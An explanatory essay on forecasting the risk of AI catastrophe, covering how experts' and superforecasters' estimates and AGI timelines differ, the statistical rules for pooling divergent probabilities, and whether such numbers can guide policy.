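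When the institute could measure accuracy directly, the more accurate forecasters were no more skeptical than the rest, which weakens the argument based on reciprocal scoring for the lower estimates.

The result doesn't show that accuracy is irrelevant to long-range forecasting, because the study could have missed a modest relationship between skill and views on risk. Participants differed little in accuracy, and 38 questions measure individual skill only roughly, which pulls any correlation toward zero. Even with all 169 participants, a correlation would have to be about 0.15 to stand out from chance.

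The four AI questions are more relevant to the dispute, but they mainly concern when advanced AI will arrive, and differences over timing explained only a little of the groups' disagreement about extinction. A superforecaster who learned from the benchmark results that AI was coming sooner would have reason to raise his estimate of extinction risk, but not to the experts' level unless he also changed his mind about what such systems would do.

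More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters put the chance at 1% and experts at 9%. A yes would favor the experts' forecast by 9 to 1, while a no would favor the superforecasters' by only 1.09 to 1.

### Timelines have moved closer

The institute also runs a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public, so it can ask the same people the same question twice. In the summer of 2025, panelists estimated how large an effect AI would have on society by 2040, on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver that puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that they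 answered again in April and May 2026.

| Average expected level | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

The superforecasters moved almost twice as far as the experts, which cut the gap between the two groups from 0.36 to 0.17. The public barely moved and ended up further from both.

Similar averages can hide individual disagreement. Over nine months of the same news, 15% of all participants raised their forecast by more than one level and 11% lowered it by more than one. Some may have interpreted the news differently, while others may have just given a different answer to a vague question the second time. The share of experts who considered level 8 the most likely rose from 38% to 53%, so more of them now have the same best guess, but the institute did not report whether the spread of their forecasts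 had narrowed.

The superforecasters in the panel no longer expect AI to reach particular abilities later than the experts do. Both groups gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. Here the term means a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. If the panelists do come to agree, the median superforecaster expects this to happen in 2047 and the median expert in 2050. Superforecasters also expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with an 80% success rate by 2028, while experts expected this by 2030.

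Both groups can also make the same mistake. Both expected the longest software task that AI could complete with 80% success to grow from 1.5 hours in April 2026 to about three and a half hours by the end of the year. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Most of the growth they expected by the end of the year had happened with more than seven months left. Such a result gives both groups a reason to update but doesn't support one group's view over the other's, so it can change everyone's forecast without reducing their disagreement.

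Forecasters may also become more confident about when powerful AI will arrive as they find more ways to estimate the date. If three methods each have a standard deviation of three years, their average has a standard deviation of 1.7 years when their errors are independent, but 2.4 years when the errors have a correlation of 0.5. Methods that all rely on the recent growth of AI probably have closely related errors, so their agreement justifies less confidence in the date than it appears to. It also gives no reason for confidence about whether powerful AI will be safe.

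The Forecasting Research Institute found that 70% of superforecasters on the panel expected AI to have a positive overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 58% of experts. The superforecasters therefore had both shorter timelines and a more favorable view of AI. These answers don't reveal the panelists' estimates of risk, because someone can expect a good outcome and still give catastrophe a 5% chance. To find out whether the 2023 gap has changed, researchers would need to ask the 22 original participants the original question again, and ask those whose answers had changed which evidence changed them.

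## How should divergent estimates be combined?

A government that wants a single figure for the risk of an AI catastrophe has to combine forecasts that still differ widely after weeks of argument. Pooling combines several people's probabilities into one by a fixed rule, and here the result depends heavily on the rule. At the end of the 2023 debate, the median skeptic put the risk at 0.12% and the median concerned participant put it at 20%. One standard rule, averaging the probabilities, gives 10.1%. Another, taking the geometric mean of the odds, gives 1.7%.

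### Averages, odds and medians

The simplest rule averages the probabilities, which gives 10.1%. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (Neyman, 2024) notes that averaging often does better than more sophisticated rules, which tend to fit past data too closely.

The main alternative is the geometric mean of the odds. For two forecasters, this is the square root of the product of their odds:

√(0.0012 × 0.25) = 0.0173, which is a probability of 1.7%

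It amounts to averaging their log-odds, and Neyman reports that it is typically more accurate than the plain average on real forecasts.

The third common choice is the median, the middle estimate when all are ranked. It can differ from the average only when there are at least three forecasters. Among all 22 participants in 2023, the highest final estimate from a skeptic was 2% and the lowest from a concerned participant was 2.4%, so the median was 2.2%, while the average was about 12%. The median ignores how extreme the other estimates are, but it depends heavily on who takes part. It fell between the two camps only because the organizers had recruited 11 people from each, and with twice as many skeptics it would have been a skeptic's estimate.

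The average and the geometric mean differ most in how they treat very low probabilities. Neyman imagines a monster hiding under one of three beds. One expert has looked under the first bed and another under the second, and neither saw the monster. Each gives 0.04% to the bed they checked and splits the rest evenly between the other two. The monster is almost certainly under the third bed, but averaging gives that bed only 50%. The geometric mean gives it 95%, because one expert's near-zero estimate lowers a bed's geometric mean much more than its average.

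The geometric mean's sensitivity to low estimates is an advantage when the person with the low estimate has checked directly, but it is less clearly an advantage for AI catastrophe. The lowest final estimate among the skeptics was 0.0001%. If that number replaced the median skeptic's 0.12%, the average would still be 10%, but the geometric mean would fall from 1.7% to 0.05%. Tiny estimates can depend heavily on whether people answer in odds or percentages, so the geometric mean may partly reflect the answer format. A single estimate of zero also makes the geometric mean zero, whatever the other estimates are.

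The geometric mean also depends on how a question divides up the possibilities. In another of Neyman's examples, one expert gives sun a 60% chance, cloud 36% and rain 4%, while a second gives them 75%, 5% and 20%. Geometric pooling over all three outcomes gives sun 75%, but pooling over only "sun" and "no sun" gives it 68%. The average is 67.5% either way. A panel could therefore report one risk of catastrophe if it pooled separate forecasts for extinction, collapse and neither, and a different risk if it pooled answers to a single yes-or-no question, even if no member's views changed.

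### Pooling before or after new evidence

Suppose the two forecasters learn of a finding that both consider ten times more likely if a catastrophe is coming than if it is not. An analyst could pool the forecasts after each forecaster updates, or pool their old forecasts and then update the pooled number.

| | Skeptic | Concerned participant | Average | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
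| Before the finding | 0.12% | 20% | 10.1% | 1.7% |
| Each updates, then the analyst pools | 1.2% | 71% | 36% | 14.8% |
| The analyst pools, then updates | | | 53% | 14.8% |

The average depends on whether the analyst pools before or after updating on the finding, but the geometric mean is the same either way, because the finding adds ln 10 to each forecaster's log-odds and therefore to their average log-odds. Statisticians call this property external Bayesianity, and Neyman credits Genest with showing in 1984 that the geometric mean has it. For a yes-or-no claim, the median of an odd number of forecasters is also externally Bayesian, because a shared likelihood ratio never changes their order. Lohn uses the name for a different property, that analysts can add experts to the pool in any order. If each step uses equal weights, neither the average nor the geometric mean has that property, since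 the last expert added always counts for half.

The average can be made consistent by updating its weights. The two forecasters can be treated as rival theories, each with a 50% chance of being right. Suppose the finding had a 50% chance of turning up if a catastrophe is coming and a 5% chance if not. The concerned participant then gave the finding a 14% chance and the skeptic gave it 5%. Because her theory predicted the finding better, its weight rises to 73%. With the new weights, their updated probabilities average 53%, the same as when the analyst pooled first. The 36% average comes from keeping the weights equal after the evidence has favored one forecaster.

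External Bayesianity is less useful when forecasters dispute the likelihood ratio, as they often do with AI. If the skeptic thinks the ratio is 1.1 and the concerned participant thinks it is 10, the pooled odds rise by a factor of √(1.1 × 10), or about 3.3, to give a pooled probability of 5.4%. An analyst who had pooled first would get the same answer only by choosing 3.3, a ratio that neither forecaster believes. If one said 3 and the other said 1/3, the pooled forecast wouldn't change, even though both forecasters had updated considerably. The property ensures that the order of pooling and updating doesn't matter when forecasters agree on the ratio, but it gives no reason to think that a compromise between two disputed ratios is correct.

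No rule for combining forecasts has all three of the attractive properties that Neyman lists. The first is that the rule keeps a probability everyone already agrees on. The second is that the pooled probability of an outcome depends only on the probabilities forecasters gave that outcome. The third, external Bayesianity, is that pooling and then updating on shared evidence gives the same result as updating and then pooling. Only averaging has the first two properties, and it lacks the third.

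### Pushing the pooled number further

On a yes-or-no question, all of these rules give an answer between the lowest and highest forecasts. Sometimes the right answer lies outside that range. In Neyman's example, a coin's probability of landing heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Two experts each start with a probability of 1/2 that tomorrow's toss will be heads. Each then sees one toss land heads and raises that probability to 2/3.

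If they saw the same toss, the pooled answer should be 2/3, because there is only one toss of evidence. If they saw different tosses, it should be 3/4, because there were two heads. The average, the geometric mean and the median all give 2/3 in both cases.

Extremizing corrects for this by moving the pooled forecast further from the prior:

extremized log-odds = prior log-odds + k × (pooled log-odds − prior log-odds)

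If the forecasters all have the same evidence, k should be 1, which means no extremizing. If n forecasters have evidence that is independent given the outcome, k should be n, so that their evidence adds up. For two different tosses of Neyman's coin, k should be about 1.6, because tosses of one coin with an unknown bias provide partly overlapping evidence. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* shows more generally how the best amount of extremizing varies with the overlap in forecasters' information. According to Neyman, a k of 2 has worked well on real forecasts.

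*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) adds an argument that doesn't depend on forecasters having separate evidence. The probability scale is compressed near 0% and 100%, so random errors push an average toward 50%. For example, suppose the right answer is 2%, and two forecasters miss it by the same distance in log-odds, one at 0.3% and the other at 13%. Their average is 6.7%, more than three times the right answer. This problem doesn't affect the median or, arguably, the average of the log-odds. It is therefore a reason to distrust plain averages of AI risk forecasts, but not to extremize a geometric mean.

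The argument from separate evidence is weak for AI risk. The 2023 participants spent eight weeks exchanging what they knew, and AI forecasters generally read the same papers and test the same systems. Some of their knowledge, such as impressions from years of work, remains private, so k may be slightly above 1. But if several forecasters have each counted the same finding five times, their estimates are already too extreme, and the pooled estimate should move back toward the prior. *Extremizing and Antiextremizing in Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* is named for these two opposite corrections.

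A more basic difficulty is that extremizing needs an agreed prior. *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean* points out that extremizing moves a forecast directly away from a prior, though people often describe it less precisely as moving the forecast toward the nearer of 0% and 100%. With a k of 2, the pooled 1.7% becomes 0.03% if the prior is 50% and 23% if the prior is 0.1%. The skeptics and the concerned group disagree largely about the prior, so they would also disagree about which direction to move the forecast.

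### Ten essays at 20%

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) used extremizing to argue for lower estimates in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*. They had entered the essay in an Open Philanthropy contest whose judges put the chance of AI that could do nearly all valuable work at human cost by 2043 at roughly 10% to 45%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders multiplied ten conditional probabilities and got 0.4%. In an appendix, they argued that just reading such essays should make the judges more confident. If ten essayists all estimated 20%, they suggested, the judges should move to 10% or even 7%, provided the essays drew on different sources, "which they undoubtedly will".

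They illustrate the idea with a president whose ten advisers each give a raid a 70% chance of success. If the advisers are clones working from the same information, the president should stay at 70%. If one has satellite data, another has broken a code and a third has a human source, his estimate should be much higher. Ten contest essays are closer to the clones than Allyn-Feuer and Sanders allow, because their authors would know different fields but most of them would rely on the same published figures for computing costs, chip production and AI performance.

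The direction of the adjustment is also doubtful. Going from 20% to 10% or 7%, with a k between 1.6 and 1.9, makes sense if the prior was 50%. But in another appendix to the same essay, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders list two scenarios with transformative AI and twenty without, and write that this might suggest a neutral prior of 9%. With that prior, estimates of 20% from ten essays are evidence in favor of transformative AI, and the same amount of extremizing would raise the judges' estimate to between 30% and 36%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that a different list could have suggested 91%, so the judges would need to settle the prior before extremizing in either direction.

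New information should usually bring a forecaster closer to certainty. A forecaster who starts at 20% and consults a perfect oracle has an 80% chance of dropping to zero and a 20% chance of rising to 100%. The expected estimate is still 20%, as the martingale property requires, so expecting to become more certain is no reason to lower the estimate beforehand.

### Separating shared evidence from private evidence

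An analyst who sees only the final probabilities often can't tell how much evidence lies behind them. Babichenko and Garber (2018), in *Learning of Optimal Forecast Aggregation in Partial Evidence Environments*, give an example with a prior of 1/2 and three independent signals, each of which points to the truth with probability 3/4. One expert sees the first and second signals, and the other sees the second and third.

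Suppose the second signal is yes and the others are no. Each expert sees one yes and one no, so both report 1/2. But two of the three signals are no, so the correct estimate from all the evidence is 1/4. If all three signals were reversed, both experts would still report 1/2, but the correct estimate would be 3/4. No rule that uses only the two reports can distinguish these cases, and extremizing leaves 1/2 unchanged.

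Babichenko and Garber prove that in many other arrangements, an analyst can learn the best way to combine experts' forecasts from a long enough record of their past forecasts and the outcomes. In this arrangement, even an unlimited record would not help, and no such record exists for AI catastrophe anyway.

Asking the experts for likelihood ratios would solve the problem immediately. Both would say that the shared signal favors yes by 3 to 1, and each would say that their private signal favors no by 3 to 1. The analyst counts the shared signal once:

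1 × 3 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/3, which is a probability of 1/4

The same approach could show where AI forecasters agree. The best crux of the 2023 project was whether evaluators would find that AI systems could replicate and avoid shutdown. A yes had a likelihood ratio of 1.1 for the typical skeptic and 1.5 for the typical concerned participant. Their probabilities of catastrophe differed by more than a factor of 100, but they were fairly close on how strongly a yes would support it. A policymaker with her own prior could apply a ratio in that range directly, whereas a pooled posterior would also include the forecasters' priors.

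Likelihood ratios have drawbacks too. Forecasters have little practice in stating them, and the ratio for one finding can depend on which others a person has already counted. A reader who multiplied separate ratios for five articles about one experiment would still be counting that experiment five times. Some evidence is also hard to itemize. An engineer may have a sense of how AI systems fail that she can't split into separate findings, each with its own ratio.

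In *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information is Shared*, Palley and Soll (2019) ask each person for their own estimate and a guess at the average of everyone else's. The difference between the two answers helps separate what the group shares from what individuals know privately.

Suppose forecasters are predicting when AI will reach some milestone. All have read a report that points to 2040, and each also has a private finding of equal quality. The private findings average 2060. Each forecaster weights the report and her own finding equally, so the forecasts average 2050. With many forecasters, that is too early, because a single report has received half the weight. Each forecaster expects other people's private findings to resemble her own estimate, so she guesses that their forecasts will fall between her estimate and 2040. These guesses average 2045. Minimal pivoting, the simplest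 version of the method, takes the five-year gap between the average forecast and the average guess and adds it to the average forecast, giving 2055. This removes half of the error. *Neutral Pivoting* (Rilling, 2024) proposes a larger correction.

Palley's *Eliciting and Aggregating Forecasts When Information is Shared* found in three experiments, two of them with real-world forecasts, that minimal pivoting could significantly outperform the crowd's average. The 2022 tournament collected similar information, since participants made their own forecasts and predicted one another's. But minimal pivoting is a poor fit for small probabilities. Palley and Soll found that, when people estimated the bias of a coin, the method tended to work less well for biases near 0 or 1. If forecasters put the risk of catastrophe at 1% on average and guessed that others would say 3%, the method would give −1%.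 It also relies on people guessing sensibly about each other's forecasts, and strong proponents of AI risk in the tournament overestimated other people's long-range forecasts.

A panel can also preserve its members' private information by collecting estimates before anyone talks. *Harnessing the wisdom of crowds* (2020) reports experiments on Estimize.com, a site where users post financial forecasts. The consensus was more accurate when users forecast independently, and the site began hiding forecasts in November 2015. Unlike such a site, a panel on AI risk may need discussion, for example to make sure that everyone means the same thing by "catastrophe". It could keep the independent estimates as well by recording forecasts before and after its members talk.

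### Widening ranges to allow for disagreement

Forecasts of dates raise a different problem, because each forecaster's range may be too narrow. The distance between forecasters gives some idea of how much. If an analyst averages several people's probability curves, the result is a mixture, whose variance has two parts:

variance of the mixture = average variance within forecasters + variance between their means

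Published timelines can be far apart. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that tournament superforecasters in 2022 gave a 25% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2048. In 2023 Samotsvety, a group of especially successful forecasters, gave about a 28% chance by 2030. The release of ChatGPT between the two surveys probably accounts for some of that gap.

Take two forecasters with bell-shaped beliefs about the year of some milestone. One centers on 2035 with a standard deviation of 5 years, and the other centers on 2055 with a standard deviation of 10 years. With equal weights:

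variance of the mixture = (5² + 10²)/2 + 10² = 62.5 + 100 = 162.5

The standard deviation is the square root of this, 12.7 years. Other ways of combining the two forecasts give much narrower ranges:

| | Center | Standard deviation | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early forecaster | 2035 | 5 | 2027–2043 |
| Late forecaster | 2055 | 10 | 2039–2071 |
| Treat them as independent measurements | 2039 | 4.5 | 2032–2046 |
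| Geometric mean of the two curves | 2039 | 6.3 | 2029–2049 |
| Mixture | 2045 | 12.7 | 2028–2068 |

Treating the forecasts as independent measurements produces a range narrower than either forecaster's own, although the two disagree by twenty years. The geometric mean is only slightly better. Its width depends on how confident the forecasters are, not on how far apart their forecasts are. If the late forecaster moved to 2095, the geometric mean's standard deviation would still be 6.3 years, while the mixture's would rise to 31. A rule that handles shared evidence well on a yes-or-no question can therefore hide a disagreement about dates.

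The mixture suits the kind of overconfidence that Van den Steen described, in which forecasters misjudge how precise their sources are. If many forecasters rely on the same large set of equally good sources, but each independently rates every source at 1.5 or 0.5 times its true precision, their errors have 1.25 times the variance they expect. Their estimates also scatter around the group's average with 0.25 times the variance they expect. The mixture adds this scatter to the expected variance, so its total matches the variance of an individual forecaster's errors. The group's average is more accurate than an individual, so a range of that width around the average would be slightly too wide.

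The mixture doesn't account for errors that all the forecasters share. If they all trust a benchmark that makes AI look more capable than it is, their forecasts will agree and the mixture will be narrow but wrong. Agreement reached through discussion is hard to interpret for the same reason. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that, during the 2022 tournament, the standard deviation of superforecasters' median dates for advanced AI fell by 38%, while the domain experts' rose by 35%. The superforecasters may have pooled useful knowledge, which would justify a narrower range, or they may have deferred to each other, which would not.

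### Giving some forecasters more weight

Weighting the two forecasts equally is also a choice, and other weights change the result. If the skeptic's 0.12% gets two thirds of the weight and the concerned participant's 20% gets one third, the geometric mean of odds gives a probability of 0.7%, and the average of the probabilities is 6.7%. With the weights reversed, the results are 4.0% and 13.4%.

On questions that resolve quickly, it is sensible to weight forecasters by past accuracy. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues list identifying talented forecasters among the five things that made their team successful in an earlier forecasting tournament. But in the 2022 tournament, short-range accuracy had almost no correlation with forecasts of long-range risk, so weighting people by it would shift the pooled estimate of AI catastrophe very little, except by chance. Larger adjustments would require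 judging whose kind of expertise matters, and forecasters disagree about that as well.

### Should a pooled number guide policy?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that governments should not use these estimates, pooled or not. They think a forecaster can justify a probability to a skeptic by pointing to similar past events, deriving it from a theory, or appealing to a good track record. Insurers have data on millions of past car accidents, and astronomers can extrapolate from small asteroid impacts to large ones. AI catastrophe has no close precedent and no accepted theory, so forecasters are left with their own judgment. They add that a guess does not justify restricting people's freedom in a democracy, where the state owes people reasons they could accept.

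Critics of pooling see no reason to expect it to help, since most forecasters may share the same biases. They are right that pooling doesn't remove a shared bias. If everyone's log-odds are too high by 2, so is the geometric mean of their odds, and a pooled estimate of 1.7% should have been 0.2%. These critics suspect that the shared bias is upward, partly because people who fear AI are more likely to join the communities that forecast it. Selection also affects the people who build AI, possibly in the opposite direction, so the size and even the direction of the overall bias are uncertain.

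Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a track record could never show that a forecaster overestimates rare risks. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. They calculate that it would take about 100 million forecasts from each to be 95% sure that the better forecaster had the better score, and about a trillion under a scoring rule based on squared errors.

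Those figures depend on a setup in which the two forecasters answer different questions and only 1% of the questions concern events rare enough for their answers to differ. If both answered the same questions, all about events with true probabilities below 1%, roughly a thousand questions would be enough under either scoring rule. Overestimates of rare risks are therefore detectable in fields that produce many comparable rare events. There is no such set of events for AI catastrophe, so the objection still holds for the case that Narayanan and Kapoor care about. Their advice on whom to trust is weaker. They say that governments that give these numbers any weight should prefer forecasting experts to AI experts, but the two groups have been about equally accurate on the tournament's short-range questions.

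Lohn, writing for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, also thinks a single probability is not enough, but would keep it and add two numbers, belief and plausibility. Belief is the strength of the evidence that a catastrophe will happen. Plausibility is one minus the strength of the evidence that it won't. The difference between plausibility and belief is ignorance.

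Separating Belief from Plausibility can change what a disagreement seems to be about. Lohn shows that the skeptics' 0.1% and the concerned group's 25% are both compatible with a Belief of 0.05%, if the skeptics' Plausibility is about 50% and the concerned group's is nearly 100%. The two groups would then disagree only about the evidence against catastrophe. This is speculative, since nobody has asked either group for these values, and Lohn thinks the concerned group probably has a higher Belief.

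Belief and Plausibility are no easier to combine than probabilities. Lohn considers two experts who are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If they are ignorant about the rest, their combined Belief is 32% and their Plausibility is 100%. If they are instead certain that the rest points to safety, Dempster's rule gives 4.2% for both Belief and Plausibility. Yager's rule treats the conflict between the experts as ignorance and gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%. Lohn acknowledges that having several methods with such varied results is an important shortcoming.

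The 4.2% also depends on an unstated prior. Dempster's rule multiplies the two experts' odds here, which is correct for independent evidence if both experts started at 50%. If they had started at 1%, the evidence would have raised both their estimates of catastrophe, and the correct combined probability would be 81%. For experts who have read the same articles, Lohn recommends a version of the geometric mean, which avoids this problem.

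A range of estimates can still guide a decision if the same choice is best at both ends. Suppose a safety measure would remove a tenth of the risk, and society considers its drawbacks as bad as a 0.005% chance of catastrophe. The measure is worth adopting if the risk is above 0.05%, so forecasters at 0.12% and 20% should both support it. If the drawbacks were a hundred times worse, the risk would have to be above 5%. The two forecasters would then disagree, and a government that pooled their estimates would adopt the measure if it averaged the probabilities but reject it if it averaged the log-odds. A range from 0.05% to nearly 100%, like the one Lohn constructs for the concerned group, would settle few decisions about measures with either small or large drawbacks.

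Some people with low estimates already reason this way, like the skeptic in 2023 who thought that a 1% chance of mass death called for the same policy as a 25% chance. Narayanan and Kapoor object to this reasoning because even a 1% risk to billions of lives could seem to justify stopping AI development, and they think the evidence for the 1% is far too thin for that. They prefer policies that suit a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible.

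A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay replied that uncertainty is also a reason to choose policies that would do some good if the risk is high. Someone who thinks the risk is unknowable also can't be confident that restricting AI would increase it, as Narayanan and Kapoor say it probably would. Another reader pointed out that a government needs to know how much a policy would change the risk, which it can't learn from a single probability of catastrophe. If forecasters lower their estimates because they expect regulation, as some did in 2023, an opponent of regulation could cite the lower numbers as a reason not to regulate. Asking each forecaster for one probability with a policy and another without it would prevent that mistake.

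## How far can these models be tested on AI risk?

The explanations for why forecasters stay so far apart predict different changes in their forecasts. The table below compares two forecasters who see the same evidence. The gap is their disagreement on a yes-or-no claim such as "catastrophe by 2100", and the ranges are for dates.

| Explanation | Gap in log-odds | Ranges | After a surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
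| Different priors, agreed likelihoods | Stays the same | Narrow, and come to overlap | Both move equally far in log-odds |
| Disputed meaning of evidence | Can grow, shrink or stay the same | Narrow, but may stop overlapping | They move by different amounts, sometimes in opposite directions |
| Misjudged precision | Changes when they trust a source to different degrees | Too narrow by a roughly constant factor | Whoever trusts the source more moves further |
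| Correlation neglect | Can change when old news is repeated | Increasingly too narrow as reports pile up | They move too far, and again with each repeat |
| Confirmatory bias | Tends to grow if they lean opposite ways | Usually too narrow | Unwelcome news moves them too little, or backwards |

In Rabin and Schrag's model of confirmatory bias, people misread evidence against whichever answer they consider more likely. Someone who gives catastrophe a 25% chance thinks it probably won't happen, so the model implies she would misread warnings as reassurance, just as a skeptic would. Confirmatory bias could explain why she stays concerned despite reassuring evidence only if it favored another belief she holds, such as "AI is more dangerous than most technologies".

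Telling the explanations apart takes more than a list of final probabilities:

| Explanation | Data that would identify it | Available for AI risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Different priors, agreed likelihoods | Likelihood ratios stated before a result, and forecasts after it | In part. The 2023 project recorded how 22 people expected to react, but not how they reacted |
| Disputed meaning of evidence | The same, plus beliefs about matters such as the quality of safety tests | In part. Field's survey covered such beliefs, but not likelihood ratios |
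| Misjudged precision | Many date ranges with known answers, and each person's ratings of their sources | Very little. Only four AI questions from the 2022 tournament had resolved by mid-2025, and there are no ratings |
| Correlation neglect | Forecasts before and after a second report of a study the person already knows | Not from the 2022 or 2023 projects |
| Confirmatory bias | Readings of the same unclear report by people given different first impressions at random | Only from experiments on other subjects |

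The 2023 debate is consistent with almost all of these models. It barely changed the gap between the groups' median forecasts, measured in log-odds, which is roughly what we would expect if participants had different priors but agreed on the likelihoods. But the gap would also have changed little if participants had misread the arguments or had already heard most of them.

It is also unclear how much evidence the forecasters shared. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one participant in the 2022 tournament recalled that replies often took more than a week, and that by then they had forgotten the details of their own forecast.

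The 2023 cruxes offer a better test. Suppose evaluators announced that leading AI models could replicate and avoid being shut down. Going by their earlier answers, Blake (the typical skeptic) should hardly change his estimate, and Yael (the typical concerned participant) should raise hers to 30.5%. If her estimate kept rising during a week of commentary that added no new facts, she would probably be counting the announcement more than once. If Blake's estimate fell, he would have to explain why a result he had expected to raise it slightly had lowered it.

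### What the movement test would need

The movement test compares how far a person's probabilities move with how far her uncertainty falls. It is attractive for AI risk because it can use forecasts of events that haven't happened yet. But it needs a lot of movement. Augenblick and Rabin recommend, based on simulations, using their main version only when the squared changes in probability add up to at least 3.

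The test should need only 16 independent questions if forecasters start at 25% and follow their questions until the answers are known. If they start at 0.1%, it would need about 3,000. If the answers aren't known, the test can use only the changes in forecasts along the way. The median concerned participant went from 25% to 20% in 2023, a squared change of 0.0025, and the test would need 1,200 independent changes of that size. The skeptics went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the test would need 75 million changes of that size. Independent changes are also scarce, because AI forecasters mostly react to the same news.

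A single forecaster's history can fail the test only if it is very erratic, for example if it swings between 25% and 50% dozens of times. It can't fail for moving too little, because a correct forecaster may well see only a long run of unsurprising news. The test therefore can't show that any one skeptic was too stubborn.

Small random errors look like excess movement. If a forecaster at 25% reports her probability every month for ten years, and each report is off by about three percentage points, the errors alone add about 0.22 to her total movement. Her beliefs should move by no more than 0.19, on average, over those ten years.

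Testing whether people revise their forecasts of dates reasonably requires knowing their uncertainty as well as their best guesses. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any series of average estimates could be likely for some forecaster who is reasoning correctly, because someone with a wide enough range can reasonably make large revisions. The aggregate forecast for machines that outperform humans at every task moved from 2060 to 2047 between the surveys that Grace and colleagues ran in 2022 and 2023, after moving by only one year in the previous six. The size of that jump doesn't show that anyone overreacted. To test for overreaction, researchers would have to follow the same people over time and record their ranges. The expected square of the change in a forecaster's average date should equal the expected fall in variance, so someone who starts with a standard deviation of ten years can expect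 to make four revisions of five years each before no uncertainty remains.

The test has worked in fields with more data. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to forecasts by more than 3,000 people on nearly 300 geopolitical questions, and found that beliefs moved 20% more than the fall in uncertainty justified. People who moved too much on one question tended to do so on others. *How Much Can I Make?* (Brown and Chan, 2025) found that Americans' wage expectations moved more than five times as much as they should have, and its simulations suggest that measurement error is unlikely to explain all of the excess.

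With enough data on AI, the test could help separate some of the errors. Overreacting to signals produces too much movement, as does double-counting once the answers are known, while strong confirmation bias produces too little. But if some members of a panel double-counted evidence and others resisted it, the two errors could cancel out and the panel as a whole would pass.

### No outcome will score the forecast in time

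Nobody can yet check a forecast of AI catastrophe by 2100 against the outcome, so a concerned forecaster who calls a skeptic overconfident is only restating their disagreement.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock argue in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk, because feedback on accuracy is slow and nearer-term questions that stand in for the long-run outcome are hard to find. The institute plans to compare the accuracy of the 2022 participants' forecasts for 2024, 2030 and 2050. If the same people do well on all three, there will be more reason to trust their forecasts for 2100, but the comparison can't be finished until the middle of the century.

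The lack of a track record matters most for forecasts of catastrophic outcomes, where experts disagree most. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, found that typical ratings of expected harm clustered around "substantial", but that experts differed sharply on the probability of catastrophe.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) raises a similar criticism of forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive, and predicts that experts will keep disagreeing until it arrives or clearly fails to. Even the arrival of human-level AI would settle only the question of timing.

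### Arguments are not observations

Much of what AI forecasters share is argument. Bayes' rule does not naturally account for arguments, because it assumes that a person already knows everything that follows from each hypothesis she is considering.

Someone might reasonably give 8,051 a 50% chance of being prime, then drop to zero when a friend points out that it is 83 × 97. She has learned nothing new about the world, since the answer followed from arithmetic she already accepted. An ideal Bayesian would have started at zero and given the friend's remark a likelihood ratio of 1.

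An argument that advanced AI systems would seek power is partly like this. If it is valid, its conclusion already followed from premises the reader accepted before she heard it. The rule can't be used to work out how far she should change her forecast, because it describes someone who would already have made the change. Two forecasters could also start with the same prior, see the same facts and still disagree because one has thought through more of the implications. None of the five explanations in the table covers that case.

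The usual fix is to treat meeting a convincing argument as an observation. Suppose a skeptic at 0.1% thinks that clever people could produce an argument this convincing for 90% of true conclusions and 60% of false ones. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, so he should move to 0.15%. If he thought the figure for false conclusions was only 10%, he should move to about 0.9%. But this method considers only how persuasive such arguments tend to be and ignores whether the steps of this one hold up, which a careful reader would want to check.

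Forecasters may not share the concepts that the arguments rely on. *Why They Disagree* (2025) compared arguments by prominent AI optimists and pessimists on a popular podcast, and found that the two sides differed mainly in their causal models, forecasts and ideas of what intelligence and control are. If one person thinks control means being able to switch a machine off, and another thinks it means knowing what the machine is trying to do, they are assigning probabilities to different sets of hypotheses.

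### When the true story is on nobody's list

A forecaster can only update the probabilities of possibilities she has thought of. Suppose she knows that 100 AI systems have passed a safety test. She considers only two theories, that 10% of such systems later misbehave or that 40% do, and gives each a 50% chance. The true rate is 20%, and 20 of the 100 systems later misbehave.

odds of the 10% theory against the 40% theory = (0.1/0.4)²⁰ × (0.9/0.6)⁸⁰ ≈ 111

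She is now 99% sure that the rate is 10%, which is half the true figure. A second forecaster, whose theories are 30% and 60%, watches the same systems and becomes almost certain that the rate is 30%. Both have followed Bayes' rule exactly, and watching more systems would make both more certain.

*Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (Berk, 1966) shows that, under certain conditions, beliefs end up confined to a set of hypotheses that depends on the model, what the prior allows and the process producing the observations. The set contains only the truth if the model is correct, but it can contain several hypotheses otherwise, and beliefs need not settle on one of them.

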